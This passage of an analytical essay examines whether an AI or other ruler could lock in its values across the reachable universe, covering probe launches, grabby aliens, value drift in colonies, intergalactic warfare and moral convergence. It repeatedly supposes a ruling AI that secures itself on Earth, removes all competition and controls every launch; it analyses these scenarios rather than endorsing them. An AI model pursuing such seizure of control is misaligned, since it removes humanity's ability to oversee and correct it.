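The observable universe is much larger than the reachable part, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Light from its most distant parts set out soon after the Big Bang, when everything was much closer together. Less than 5% of its volume is still reachable. Ord estimates that the reachable part contains about 20 billion galaxies, compared with 400 billion in the observable universe. Nobody knows how many small, faint galaxies there are, so these counts are rough and don't seriously conflict with the 10 billion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

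About three galaxies become unreachable from Earth every year. This is one part in 5 billion of the reachable total, so the loss is a weak reason to hurry.

| Delay before leaving | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but about 55 galaxies |

The 55 galaxies in the last row are the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and Andromeda. Gravity holds the group together, so expansion won't separate its members. A much shorter delay, of ten million years, would shrink the reachable universe by only about 0.2%. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. A ruling AI could therefore spend a million years making itself secure on Earth and lose almost none of the reachable universe,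 as long as nobody else was heading for the same galaxies.

A ruler that wanted to hear back from its probes would have a much smaller domain. Once a probe moving at close to the speed of light has traveled more than 8.2 billion light years, neither it nor its signals can ever get back to Earth. Only about 2 billion galaxies are within that distance, which covers an eighth of the reachable volume.

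All these figures depend on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. When Ord wrote, measurements agreed with this to within about 10%. The DESI galaxy survey has since reported hints that dark energy is weakening. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a probe could reach. If dark energy grew denser instead, it could tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which would end any regime.

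### Sending probes to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a five-step plan for a civilisation to set out for every galaxy in range using the resources of one solar system. They wanted to show how easily aliens could have reached Earth, but used humanity as the example.

1. Design a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from local materials.
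2. Surround the Sun with solar collectors.
3. Use the energy to launch probes directly at other galaxies, each carrying a replicator.
4. Have each probe slow down with a rocket when it arrives.
5. Have the replicator land on an asteroid or planet, build new collectors and launch probes at the other stars in its galaxy.

The collectors would be thin mirrors made from the planet Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine material for more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each batch of rock takes five years to turn into working collectors, and that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet. Even so, Mercury would be used up in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

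The launcher would stay behind. It might be a long magnetic gun or a powerful laser, so the probe wouldn't have to carry fuel for speeding up. The energy needed to launch a probe of mass *m* at speed *v* is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

A 5 kg probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light (γ ≈ 7.1) has about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy. Humanity currently uses about 12 trillion watts, so one launch would take all of its power for more than two and a half days. The Sun emits that much energy in seven billionths of a second.

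The table describes the whole project for three designs, which differ in the rocket that stops the probe. The last column assumes that the collectors capture a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers waste half the energy they receive.

| Rocket for stopping | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Share of the reachable volume | Time to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
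| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | about 1.5% | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | about 10% | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | about 50% | 2.3 hours |

(The shares come from comparing the distances in *Eternity in six hours* with Ord's 16.5 billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's.) MacAskill similarly estimates that reaching the other galaxies would take minutes to hours of the Sun's energy output.

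A probe's speed greatly affects how much of the universe it could reach, partly because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe. By the time distances have doubled, a probe launched at 50% of light speed has slowed to about 28%, while one launched at 99% is still moving at 96%. A slower probe can regain much of the lost speed by stopping on the way to relaunch. Colonists who kept up a steady 50% of light speed would get half as far as light and so reach an eighth of the volume, compared with 1.5% if they coasted without relaunching. At a steady 10%, they would reach a thousandth.

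So "minutes to hours" is a fair estimate of the energy, but the lowest-energy design in the table would leave almost all of the reachable universe unclaimed. A ruler that wanted most of it would need something close to the antimatter design, or many rounds of relaunching at very high speed.

### Stopping, dust and copying

Launch may be the easiest part of an interstellar journey. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) concludes that rockets are unlikely to get extremely close to the speed of light, because nearly all of their starting mass would have to be fuel, but that pushing a craft with a beam avoids this limit. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026), however, treats energy as the main obstacle to interstellar travel. It investigates whether pulsars, the fast-spinning remnants of dead stars, could launch probes, perhaps by accelerating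 ones that carry an electric charge.

Neither kind of launcher is waiting at the other end to stop the probe. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the probe has to bring fuel for that, and its mass at launch is

m₀ = m₁ exp(artanh(v/c) / (u/c)),

where m₁ is the mass that has to arrive, artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent and *u* is the rocket's effective exhaust speed. They assume that *u* is about 4% of light speed for fission, 8% for fusion and 57% for antimatter.

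Because of the exponential, small changes in the exhaust speed *u* have large effects on the launch mass. A fission probe needs a launch mass of 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light. If the exhaust were 10% slower, it would need more than 140 tonnes. To stop the same replicator from 99% of the speed of light, the probe would have to be heavier than Jupiter.

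A probe might need less fuel to stop if it used a large magnetic field as a sail to brake against the galaxy it was entering. The expansion of the universe could also slow it, although Ord notes that relying on this could cut the probe's range by as much as half. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out both methods to keep their assumptions cautious.

"Eternity in Six Hours" identifies dust as the other weak point. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade, which the paper assumes is the most a probe could survive. It estimates that a probe going to the farthest galaxies would meet an average of 3.4 such grains. The chance of meeting none is e^(−3.4), or about 1 in 30, so the plan is to send 40 probes to each galaxy.

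If there were ten times as much dust, each galaxy at that distance would need about 700 trillion probes. Armstrong and Sandberg say that even leaving the Local Group would then be problematic. Their formula suggests a less severe limit, since a probe could still travel a tenth as far, or 1.3 billion light years, with the original losses. The replicator could then launch new probes from there.

I find Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption about the probe's shape harder to accept. To limit collisions, they give it a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. At the density of lead, a 5 kg probe would have to be a rod more than four metres long, which might be possible, but the 15-tonne fusion probe would be a rod 13 kilometres long. A wider probe would hit far more dust, so the fusion design would need a good shield. They mention a shield that flies ahead and breaks up grains before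 they reach the probe, but they don't include it in the calculation.

Nobody has built a replicator that could do what the plan requires. The 30-gram figure is based on natural replicators such as the acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into an oak that makes more acorns. But an acorn lands in soil full of water and nutrients, not on a bare asteroid. For an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg use a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas, which would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. Launching replicators that heavy would take roughly 900 to 11,000 years of the collectors' output, depending on the rocket, which is still very short compared with the journey.

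*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, also favours small, light probes for fast missions, because they need less fuel. A superintelligence could presumably design a better replicator than people can. Sending more probes wouldn't help, though, if every replicator had the same flaw. The superintelligence might not learn of the flaw for millions of years, because the probes would have to arrive and their signals would have to travel back.

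These problems matter much less within the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that settling its whole disc with fairly slow ships would take 50 million to a billion years. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports that the choice of propulsion changes the time needed to settle the galaxy by a factor of only about 100. The expansion of the universe doesn't carry stars in the same galaxy out of reach, so a galaxy-wide regime could use slow ships and short hops.

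### Getting there first

A short head start is not enough to claim the reachable universe if a rival can launch faster probes. Suppose one power launches probes at 99% of light speed, and a rival launches its own ten years later at 99.9%. The rival's probes overtake the first ones after about 1,100 light years. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so the rival gets to practically every galaxy first. If both sides used antimatter rockets, each of the rival's probes would need about 27 times as much energy, because it would need a harder push at launch and more fuel for stopping. The rival would also lose more probes to dust, since smaller grains become dangerous at higher speeds.

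A power that already ruled the solar system could forbid other launches, but it would have to enforce the ban very strictly because probes would take few resources to build and launch. A rebel group with a small part of the Sun's output could send a few toward the edge of the reachable universe. By the time the ruler noticed, it might be too late to catch them.

Armstrong and Sandberg think this danger could lead even a ruler with no use for other galaxies to settle them. The ruler could send "police probes" to every galaxy, whose only job would be to stop anyone else from building there. That would work only if the probes could hold their territory against later arrivals, which depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space.

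A direct launch also needs few generations of replicators. One probe crosses to a galaxy and its descendants spread to the stars there, so most colonies are only two or three generations from the original design. In the older picture, settlers hop from star to star, which allows many more generations in which a colony could change. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore think their approach would make central control easier, though it doesn't settle whether colonies would keep the same values.

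### Grabby aliens

So far, the reachable universe has been assumed to be empty of aliens. If aliens are also spreading through it, life from Earth can get only the parts they don't take first. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much that might be.

One argument starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Suppose advanced life requires six "hard steps", such as the origin of life itself, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all six within time *T* is then proportional to *T*⁶, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support advanced life, most advanced life should appear far in the future.

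Hanson and colleagues explain why humans appeared early by proposing a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and stop new civilisations from arising there. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, there are no empty regions left for new ones to appear in, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky, as humans do, must have appeared before then.

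The model has three parameters, and each has its own source of evidence:

- The number of hard steps comes from the timing of events in Earth's history. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date, on the assumption that humanity is a typical candidate to become one.
- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that astronomers haven't seen any.

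An empty sky does not rule out grabby aliens that expand at nearly the speed of light, because their light would arrive only shortly before they did. Almost anyone in a position to see it would already have been overrun. If aliens expanded slowly, many civilisations like ours would see huge altered regions in the sky. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens, if they exist, probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

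On this model, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe on average, though the share close to Earth must be lower, or humans wouldn't be here. Our descendants would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives the time as roughly a billion years.

Each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most about 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion. Aliens would already hold the rest of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrived.

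Aliens would also increase the territory lost to delay. Suppose colonists from Earth and aliens on every side expand at the same speed and would meet in a billion years. Leaving a million years late would lose the colonists about 0.15% of their eventual territory, compared with 0.02% in an empty universe. That is still a small loss for a ruler that wanted to make itself secure before leaving.

### How far to trust the alien estimates

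The conclusion depends heavily on how we reason from our own existence. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk) repeats the calculation under different rules for this reasoning.

One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours theories on which there are more observers like us. Using it, Cook is almost certain that the region humanity could affect will contain many grabby civilisations. Under another rule, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, here those in civilisations like ours. Using one version of this rule, Cook is about 85% confident that the region will contain no grabby civilisations. Hanson and colleagues also implicitly used self-sampling, so Cook rejects their result without changing the basic rule.

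Much of the difference comes from whether planets around red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that last longest, can support advanced life. If they can't, humans aren't especially early and there is no need for a deadline. Cook finds that grabby aliens are likely even under self-sampling if one is certain that they can. These planets often keep one side permanently facing the star and receive strong flares, but astronomers don't know whether this rules out complex life.

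Cook also describes two possible worlds in detail, and the table compares them with Hanson and colleagues' estimates.

| Case | Share of the reachable universe Earth could get | When aliens appear |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | at most about 0.15% | a meeting in 0.2 to 2 billion years |
| Cook's crowded world | about 0.1% | visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years |
| Cook's sparse world | 31% | visible from Earth in about 20 billion years |
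| No grabby aliens | everything its probes can reach | never |

The range from 0.1% to everything is far wider than the uncertainty about rockets or dust. I wouldn't put much weight on any single row. But the calculations show that seeing no sign of other civilizations is poor evidence that the whole reachable universe is available.

Aliens might also be harder to see than the model assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine civilisations could spread without the galaxy-sized engineering that telescopes would notice. Ord describes how a civilisation could hide its expansion deliberately, by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anyone in the civilisation's path. If expansion is quiet, we can't infer from the empty sky that aliens expand fast, and slower ones could be much closer than Hanson and colleagues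 estimate.

Hanson has raised aliens as an objection to the idea that values could be locked in forever. A world government or a single AI might remove all competition on Earth, but its descendants would eventually meet alien powers that it had never controlled and that might have had billions of years longer to prepare. The two sides might fight, trade or settle on a border, and any of these could put pressure on the descendants to change their values.

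This is a good objection to "forever" and to "the whole reachable universe", but a much weaker one to the smaller claims. Even on Hanson and colleagues' figures, a regime from Earth would probably have hundreds of millions of years without outside competition, which is long enough for value lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it. The Milky Way itself is probably unclaimed. In the model's middle case, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than ten thousand ordinary civilisations for every grabby one.

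## Whether distant colonies would keep the same values

Even with no aliens in the way, a ruler that settles other stars can soon no longer govern them. A colony ten light years away that asks Earth for advice waits twenty years for the answer, and a colony in the Andromeda galaxy waits five million. Premise 5 requires the regime to stay united as it spreads. Orders can't achieve that over such distances, so the colonies have to start with the same values and keep them.

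### What a centre can still do

A regime could avoid most of the problem by staying small. Finnveden and colleagues note that a civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems, where messages would take just a few years. A regime that wanted a whole galaxy would not have this option. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) cites Forgan's work on how the speed of light prevents any single power from coordinating a galaxy, and infers that even the galaxy's defences would consist of loosely connected regional commands.

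Earth could still send messages that didn't depend on a reply. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines probes that build radio telescopes when they arrive and listen for further instructions. The ruler could then change the colonies' instructions after launch. But if its own values drifted, its messages would spread the changed values to colonies that might otherwise have kept the original ones.

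The ruler could also send a fleet to punish disobedience, but perhaps only for a limited time. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Robin Hanson describes a "crucial era" that begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later, better-equipped forces can overrun any colonists who stray. Once technology stops improving, a punishment fleet is no faster than the colonists it chases, so it can't catch those who keep moving outward.

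A ruler that waits for the best possible probes before it expands will launch probes that nobody could overtake. If it later found a mistake in their goals, it could not catch them to correct it.

### How selection could change values

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) gives the main argument that colonies' values would change. He assumes that colonies act independently, that their values differ or can change, and that an empty star belongs to whoever gets there first. Under these assumptions, a colony that spends resources on anything besides expansion launches fewer or slower probes, so its descendants fall behind. After enough time, the colonists at the frontier all descend from those who expanded fastest.

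Suppose two kinds of colony compete for a fixed number of empty stars in each generation. Racers put everything they produce into new probes, while worshippers spend 10% of it on temples. If each kind wins stars in proportion to the probes it launches, the ratio of racers to worshippers grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in every generation. If racers start with 1% of the frontier, the ratio after *n* generations is

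(1/99) × (1/0.9)ⁿ.

The table shows the racers' share of the frontier for three levels of spending on temples.

| Generations | Worshippers spend 10% | Worshippers spend 1% | Worshippers spend a trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50 | 66% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 2.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically all | 99.6% | 1% |

Nobody has to attack the worshippers or change their minds. They simply arrive too late.

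Hanson's own model is more detailed and describes a harsh life. At a stable frontier, on average only one of the probes a colony launches survives to found another colony. Colonists would therefore put a lot of resources into making probes tougher. If the risk of destruction is constant along the route, a trillion ordinary probes are worth only as much as a million that can survive twice as much danger. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

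He presents this forecast tentatively. In the 2008 essay, he gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

The number of generations matters a great deal. If colonists cross the galaxy in hops of 100 light years, they need about a thousand generations, enough for even a 1% difference in spending to decide who holds the frontier. If they launch directly at distant galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, most colonies are only two or three generations from the first. *Space races* draws the same contrast, but notes that competition might change long-range launches that aren't designed for speed.

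Selection also requires differences among the colonists. Hanson allows that a strong central government might ensure for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, and that each worked to prevent change in its neighbours, its descendants and itself. That personality would then control how colonisation went. A single AI that sent out copies of itself would start in roughly this position. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against a mixed group of colonists than against an AI that satisfies premise 3.

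### Expanding first and pursuing other aims later

Carl Shulman, one of Finnveden's co-authors, argued that even a mixed group needn't end up valuing only expansion. His 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading", compares two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

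Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then turn to making people happy. Meanwhile, their probes only have to carry an extra instruction. A probe already needs an enormous store of data to navigate and build things, so the instruction might add a billionth to it. Because the data is only a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggests the instruction might slow the journey by a trillionth.

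Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or about four days' travel. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. The expansion of the universe also limits the race to some billions of light years. In an endless race, even a tiny disadvantage could be decisive, because the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one.

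The Locusts might also destroy solar systems to gain a little speed. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do the same wherever they gained more resources than they lost. But as the empty galaxies ran out, they would have less and less reason to do this, and they could keep the last galaxies they settled intact.

Hanson agreed in the comments, provided patient colonists controlled a large share of the frontier at the start, but said the plan required "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That is a good reply if AI can have stable goals, but it makes the plan depend on premise 3.

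The plan also depends on when each group leaves. If the Locusts set out from the same place a year earlier and travel at the same speed, they reach every galaxy a year earlier, which is about a hundred times the delay that the extra instruction causes. For a ruler, one rival that leaves early may be more dangerous than many rivals that are slightly more single-minded.

The instruction also has to survive until the colonists need it, and nothing tests it along the way. A probe that has lost it flies and builds as well as the others, so the selection that keeps the rockets working doesn't preserve the instruction. Only error correction protects it.

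*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* gives an example in which each act of copying has a 99.9% chance of being perfect, and only 37% of probes are exact copies after 1,000 generations. After three generations, the figure would be 99.7%. The paper also cites a model by Chen, Ni and Ong in which mutated probes drive the original kind to extinction. Good error-correcting codes could make copying far more reliable than in that example, so accidental mutations are probably the smaller danger.

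Changes in values through learning are harder to guard against. The colonists would have to pursue expansion for billions of years as a means to something else, without coming to value it for its own sake. Arike and colleagues tested language models on a small version of this problem and got mixed results, so it may be solvable, but their test was extremely short by comparison.

### Rules for when colonies meet

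Colonies with the same values may still disagree about how to apply them. Suppose the founding AI told every colony to protect all persons. When two colonies meet a billion years later, one counts a paused digital mind as a person, while the other routinely erases such minds to save energy.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the founders could set a procedure in advance for settling such differences and give each colony a perfect copy of it. The procedure might require both branches to start up the original AI, present their cases to it and accept its decision. A simpler procedure would be to follow the practice of whichever branch had more colonies.

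Having the original AI rule on disputes could stop small differences from growing into wars, but only if each branch wanted to follow the rules and could check that the other was following them. A branch that had come to think the original AI was wrong about persons would have little reason to obey its ruling. The procedure also wouldn't help branches that the expansion of the universe had separated for good, since they could keep different interpretations forever without learning that they disagreed.

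### Attack and defence between galaxies

If colonies came to have different values, the outcome would depend partly on whether one could conquer another. Technology is defence-dominant when holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. Beren Millidge argues that war between galaxies would mostly favour defenders. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes part of his argument, and *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* reviews the physics behind it. Millidge considers two equally advanced civilisations, each controlling a whole galaxy, and three ways one could attack the other.

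The attacker could fire a powerful laser, which would arrive without warning but might miss a moving target. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Over those five million years, a space habitat that changed its speed by just one metre per second could end up about a thousand times the Earth-Sun distance from where the attacker expected it. Stars and planets can't easily dodge, so a careful defender would move to billions of small habitats on irregular paths.

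A projectile could correct its aim as it approached. At 99% of the speed of light, each kilogram of it would carry as much energy as 131 million tonnes of TNT. But light from the launch would arrive about 25,000 years before the projectile did, and the defender would only have to push it slightly off course, because space is almost entirely empty.

The attacker could also send ships to take the territory. These would need to carry fuel to slow down, and their exhaust would point straight at the defender. Millidge thinks the braking could last thousands of years and would be very easy to see.

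Several steps in this argument have problems. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is roughly

r = 1.22λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the laser array. Millidge thinks an array about a thousand kilometres wide could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that the array would have to be at least 100 billion kilometres wide. That is too high. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre and a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres, the formula gives about 100 million kilometres, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This is still about 100,000 times wider than Millidge assumed.

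*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* concludes that lasers would be ineffective between galaxies, but it overestimates the width of the spot from a one-kilometre array by a factor of about a thousand. Correcting this makes the beam a million times as intense, enough to destroy almost anything that stayed in place rather than heat it slowly, as the paper describes. Lasers could therefore be a serious threat to planets and to infrastructure around stars, and the defender's best protection is still to keep moving.

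Deflecting a projectile also takes a lot of energy, though far less than launching it. In an example from the review of Millidge's physics, a projectile of a billion kilograms is travelling at 90% of light speed, and the defender engages it 4,000 seconds before impact. To make it miss by 100 kilometres, the defender has to give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which would take about 10²⁰ joules by the review's estimate. The projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would spend only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

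Invasion ships might not need fuel to stop, because they could brake with magnetic sails. They would then take fewer resources to send, but they would not be much harder to detect, because drag would make the sails glow.

A more serious objection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equally strong. A civilisation that is a billion years ahead may be able to overwhelm a defence even if each defensive shot takes far fewer resources than each attacking one. The defender may also have to stop every self-replicating probe, since *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* argues that missing one would be enough to defeat the defence. The paper calculates that fully defending the Milky Way would require monitoring about 14 quadrillion cubic light years. If an attacker sent a million probes and the defender had a 99.9999% chance of stopping each one, there would be a 63% chance that at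 least one got through.

That probe would still have to find material and build an army without anyone noticing. In a fully settled galaxy, it would compete with an industry that had already claimed everything useful. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. A missed probe is therefore most dangerous while the galaxy is still partly empty.

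The defender's advantage is also smaller over shorter distances. Between neighbouring stars, an attacker's information is only a few years old, so targets have much less time to move. Closer to Earth, Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that conflict in space favours whoever seizes the initiative. *Colder Wars* goes further, calling pre-emptive strikes in space almost guaranteed. In an essay for Nautilus, Torres argues that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of hostile colonies is largely flawed and that delaying settlement has its own dangers.

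These views are compatible with defenders having a strong advantage between galaxies, but they make it doubtful that colonies with different values in the same galaxy would be as safe from each other.

Destroying a colony may also be much easier than conquering it. Hanson thinks an attacker might need few resources to destroy one with long-range weapons, but would gain none by doing so. In that case, a ruler that only wanted more territory would have no reason to use them, but one that wanted to stop anyone anywhere from worshipping a rival god might use them.

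### Dividing up the stars

Defence dominance would help a single ruler keep its territory, but it would also protect any rebels who escaped its control. If the ruler settled 99% of the 4.1 billion galaxies in range of Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probes and rebels settled the other 1%, the rebels would have 41 million galaxies. The ruler could eventually take these back if attack were easy, but with easy defence the rebels could keep them forever, leaving a patchwork of different values.

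The first division of the stars would then matter a great deal. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes several ways to divide them. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would get the most territory. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. People could instead try to choose a fairer principle, but they might choose a bad one. Owners could later trade or give away star systems, but MacAskill expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first.

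An agreed division would also need enforcement. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce property rights in empty star systems against probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. If he is right, the parties would have to act before launch, perhaps by building every probe to respect the agreed borders and preventing anyone from launching any other kind.

In a later essay, Hanson describes how a patchwork could arise even without an agreement. Most colonists at the frontier keep moving, but some stay behind. If the first to stay can hold a star indefinitely, the mix of values long after the frontier has passed depends mainly on who chose to stay and where. Selection at the frontier works only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, so Hanson thinks the values of those who stay could be somewhat arbitrary. The colonists who keep moving might therefore dominate the frontier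 without determining what most of the settled universe is like.

A patchwork might not be stable either. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that if many independent civilisations can each cause a galaxy-wide disaster, one of them almost inevitably will. If each of a million colonies had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be about 63%. Shared values would help only if they made every colony careful, and an advantage for defenders over attackers wouldn't help against vacuum collapse.

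If a ruler controlled every launch, defence dominance would also limit the damage from value drift. Suppose the ruler sends founders to all 4.1 billion galaxies, and each galaxy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of settling down with different values. About 4,100 galaxies would end up with different values, and the other 99.9999% would keep the ruler's. If conquest were easy, one of the 4,100 might value conquest and spread, but defence dominance would confine them all to their own galaxies.

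That result depends on the founders failing independently. If they shared a flaw, they might abandon the original values together. The colonies could then remain united, but around values the ruler never intended to spread.

Eventually, distance would protect every surviving region, even if attack were easy. Finnveden and colleagues note that in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have isolated each small group of galaxies, so an institution that controls its whole group will never face outside interference again.

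One set of values could therefore cover almost the whole region that people from Earth settle, without any central government. This would require reliable founders, few generations between them and the last colonies, and control over every early launch. Across the reachable universe, controlling launches may be the hardest of these, because a few small probes that escape in the first years could claim distant galaxies for good. Within the Milky Way, the ruler would have more time to catch an escaped group before it spread far, but slow ships and short hops would give the ruler's own colonies many more generations in which their values could change.

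## Whether the starting values would decide the outcome

Premise 6 is that different starting values would have led to different futures, which is one of five pictures of the far future that Finnveden and colleagues compare. If the premise is false, a ruler could control every launch and still make no lasting difference, because any other possible ruler would have ended up using the same galaxies in the same way.

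### Five pictures of the far future

Human extinction would make the ruler's values irrelevant only if the ruler died out too, and an AI that killed everyone would probably carry on. Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years if anything like the present danger continues. The best argument for this is that small yearly risks add up, as the EA Forum post *What is existential security* notes. An average risk of about 1 in 220,000 per year is enough to make extinction within a million years 99% likely, and Ord's estimate for this century implies a yearly risk about 400 times higher.

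Evolution toward reproductive fitness can happen without anyone agreeing to it. Groups that devote more resources to growth end up with more territory, like Hanson's colonists, while groups that object gradually lose influence until they have little left. A world government could stop this, as could binding agreements among all the major powers, or defences so strong that nobody could take anyone else's territory. A superintelligence that satisfied the earlier premises would in effect be a world government, so evolution is more likely to determine the future if no superintelligence gains that much control.

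The main argument for permanent unpredictability is that history has always been unpredictable, and nobody can foresee an idea before someone has it. But if society has a constant chance each year of entering a condition it will never leave, it will eventually enter one. This could happen, for example, if an AI's values drifted until it fixed them. The yearly chance could instead keep shrinking, so that the total chance stayed small. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if lock-in became permanently unlikely, this would suggest society had already stabilised to some extent.

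On the remaining view, many different stable futures are possible, and early events decide which one comes about. The best argument for this view is that the methods for preserving goals work for almost any goal. Error-correcting codes, for example, protect an instruction to hold elections just as well as an instruction to worship the ruler. Today's dominant values could also easily have been different. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the "Better Futures" essays by MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggests that they might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, or much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

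Finnveden and colleagues consider permanent unpredictability unlikely, but they think one could reasonably argue that extinction, evolution or moral convergence is the probable outcome. They claim only that many stable futures are possible. Premise 6 requires more, because a choice among them makes no difference if every ruler would choose the same one.

### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same values

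Moral convergence could undermine premise 6 even if the ruler had total control. According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, superintelligent minds might discover the same moral truths, much as mathematicians in different countries discover the same theorems. An AI built to spread a religion might then adopt the same policies as one built to make people happy.

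Centuries of disagreement among human philosophers may be only weak evidence against this. Bostrom compares the best of them to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are only just able to do philosophy at all. Many moral disputes also rest on disagreements about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences, and better forecasts could settle their dispute.

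MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most powerful people would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even with superintelligent advice. They reason that if a person can believe something is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, a ruler could learn the moral truth and ignore it. If moral beliefs instead always motivate people to some extent, a ruler who was happy with their present goals would have a reason to avoid learning the truth.

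If there are no moral truths independent of what people want, one could still ask what each person would want after ideal reflection. But people would have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to let reflection change their present views. They would also have to answer many separate questions. Two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences were best and which kinds of brain or computer could produce them most efficiently. If two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them.

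Some disagreements would not matter for premise 6, since two futures could differ in detail and be about equally good. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think small moral differences would often matter a lot, because technology would let each side pursue its exact ideal. Almost everyone now favours better health, which helps with nearly any goal. A life designed purely for bliss, however, might eventually contain hardly any preferences, so someone who thought a good life meant satisfying one's preferences might not value it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start in the same place are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

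Premise 6 would also fail if every ruler converged on the same *mistaken* view, so it is in one way easier to refute than they suggest. Their points about motivation and the number of open questions still apply to that case.

### Wealth and distant cooperation

People might also converge because they became extremely rich. Suppose someone gets 100 ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* on themselves, and *y* units from spending *y* on good causes. An extra unit of selfish spending brings 100/*x* units of satisfaction, which is less than the 1 unit they would get from giving it away once *x* passes 100. This person would spend everything on themselves if they had 50, but if they had a million, they would spend 100 on themselves and give away the other 999,900.

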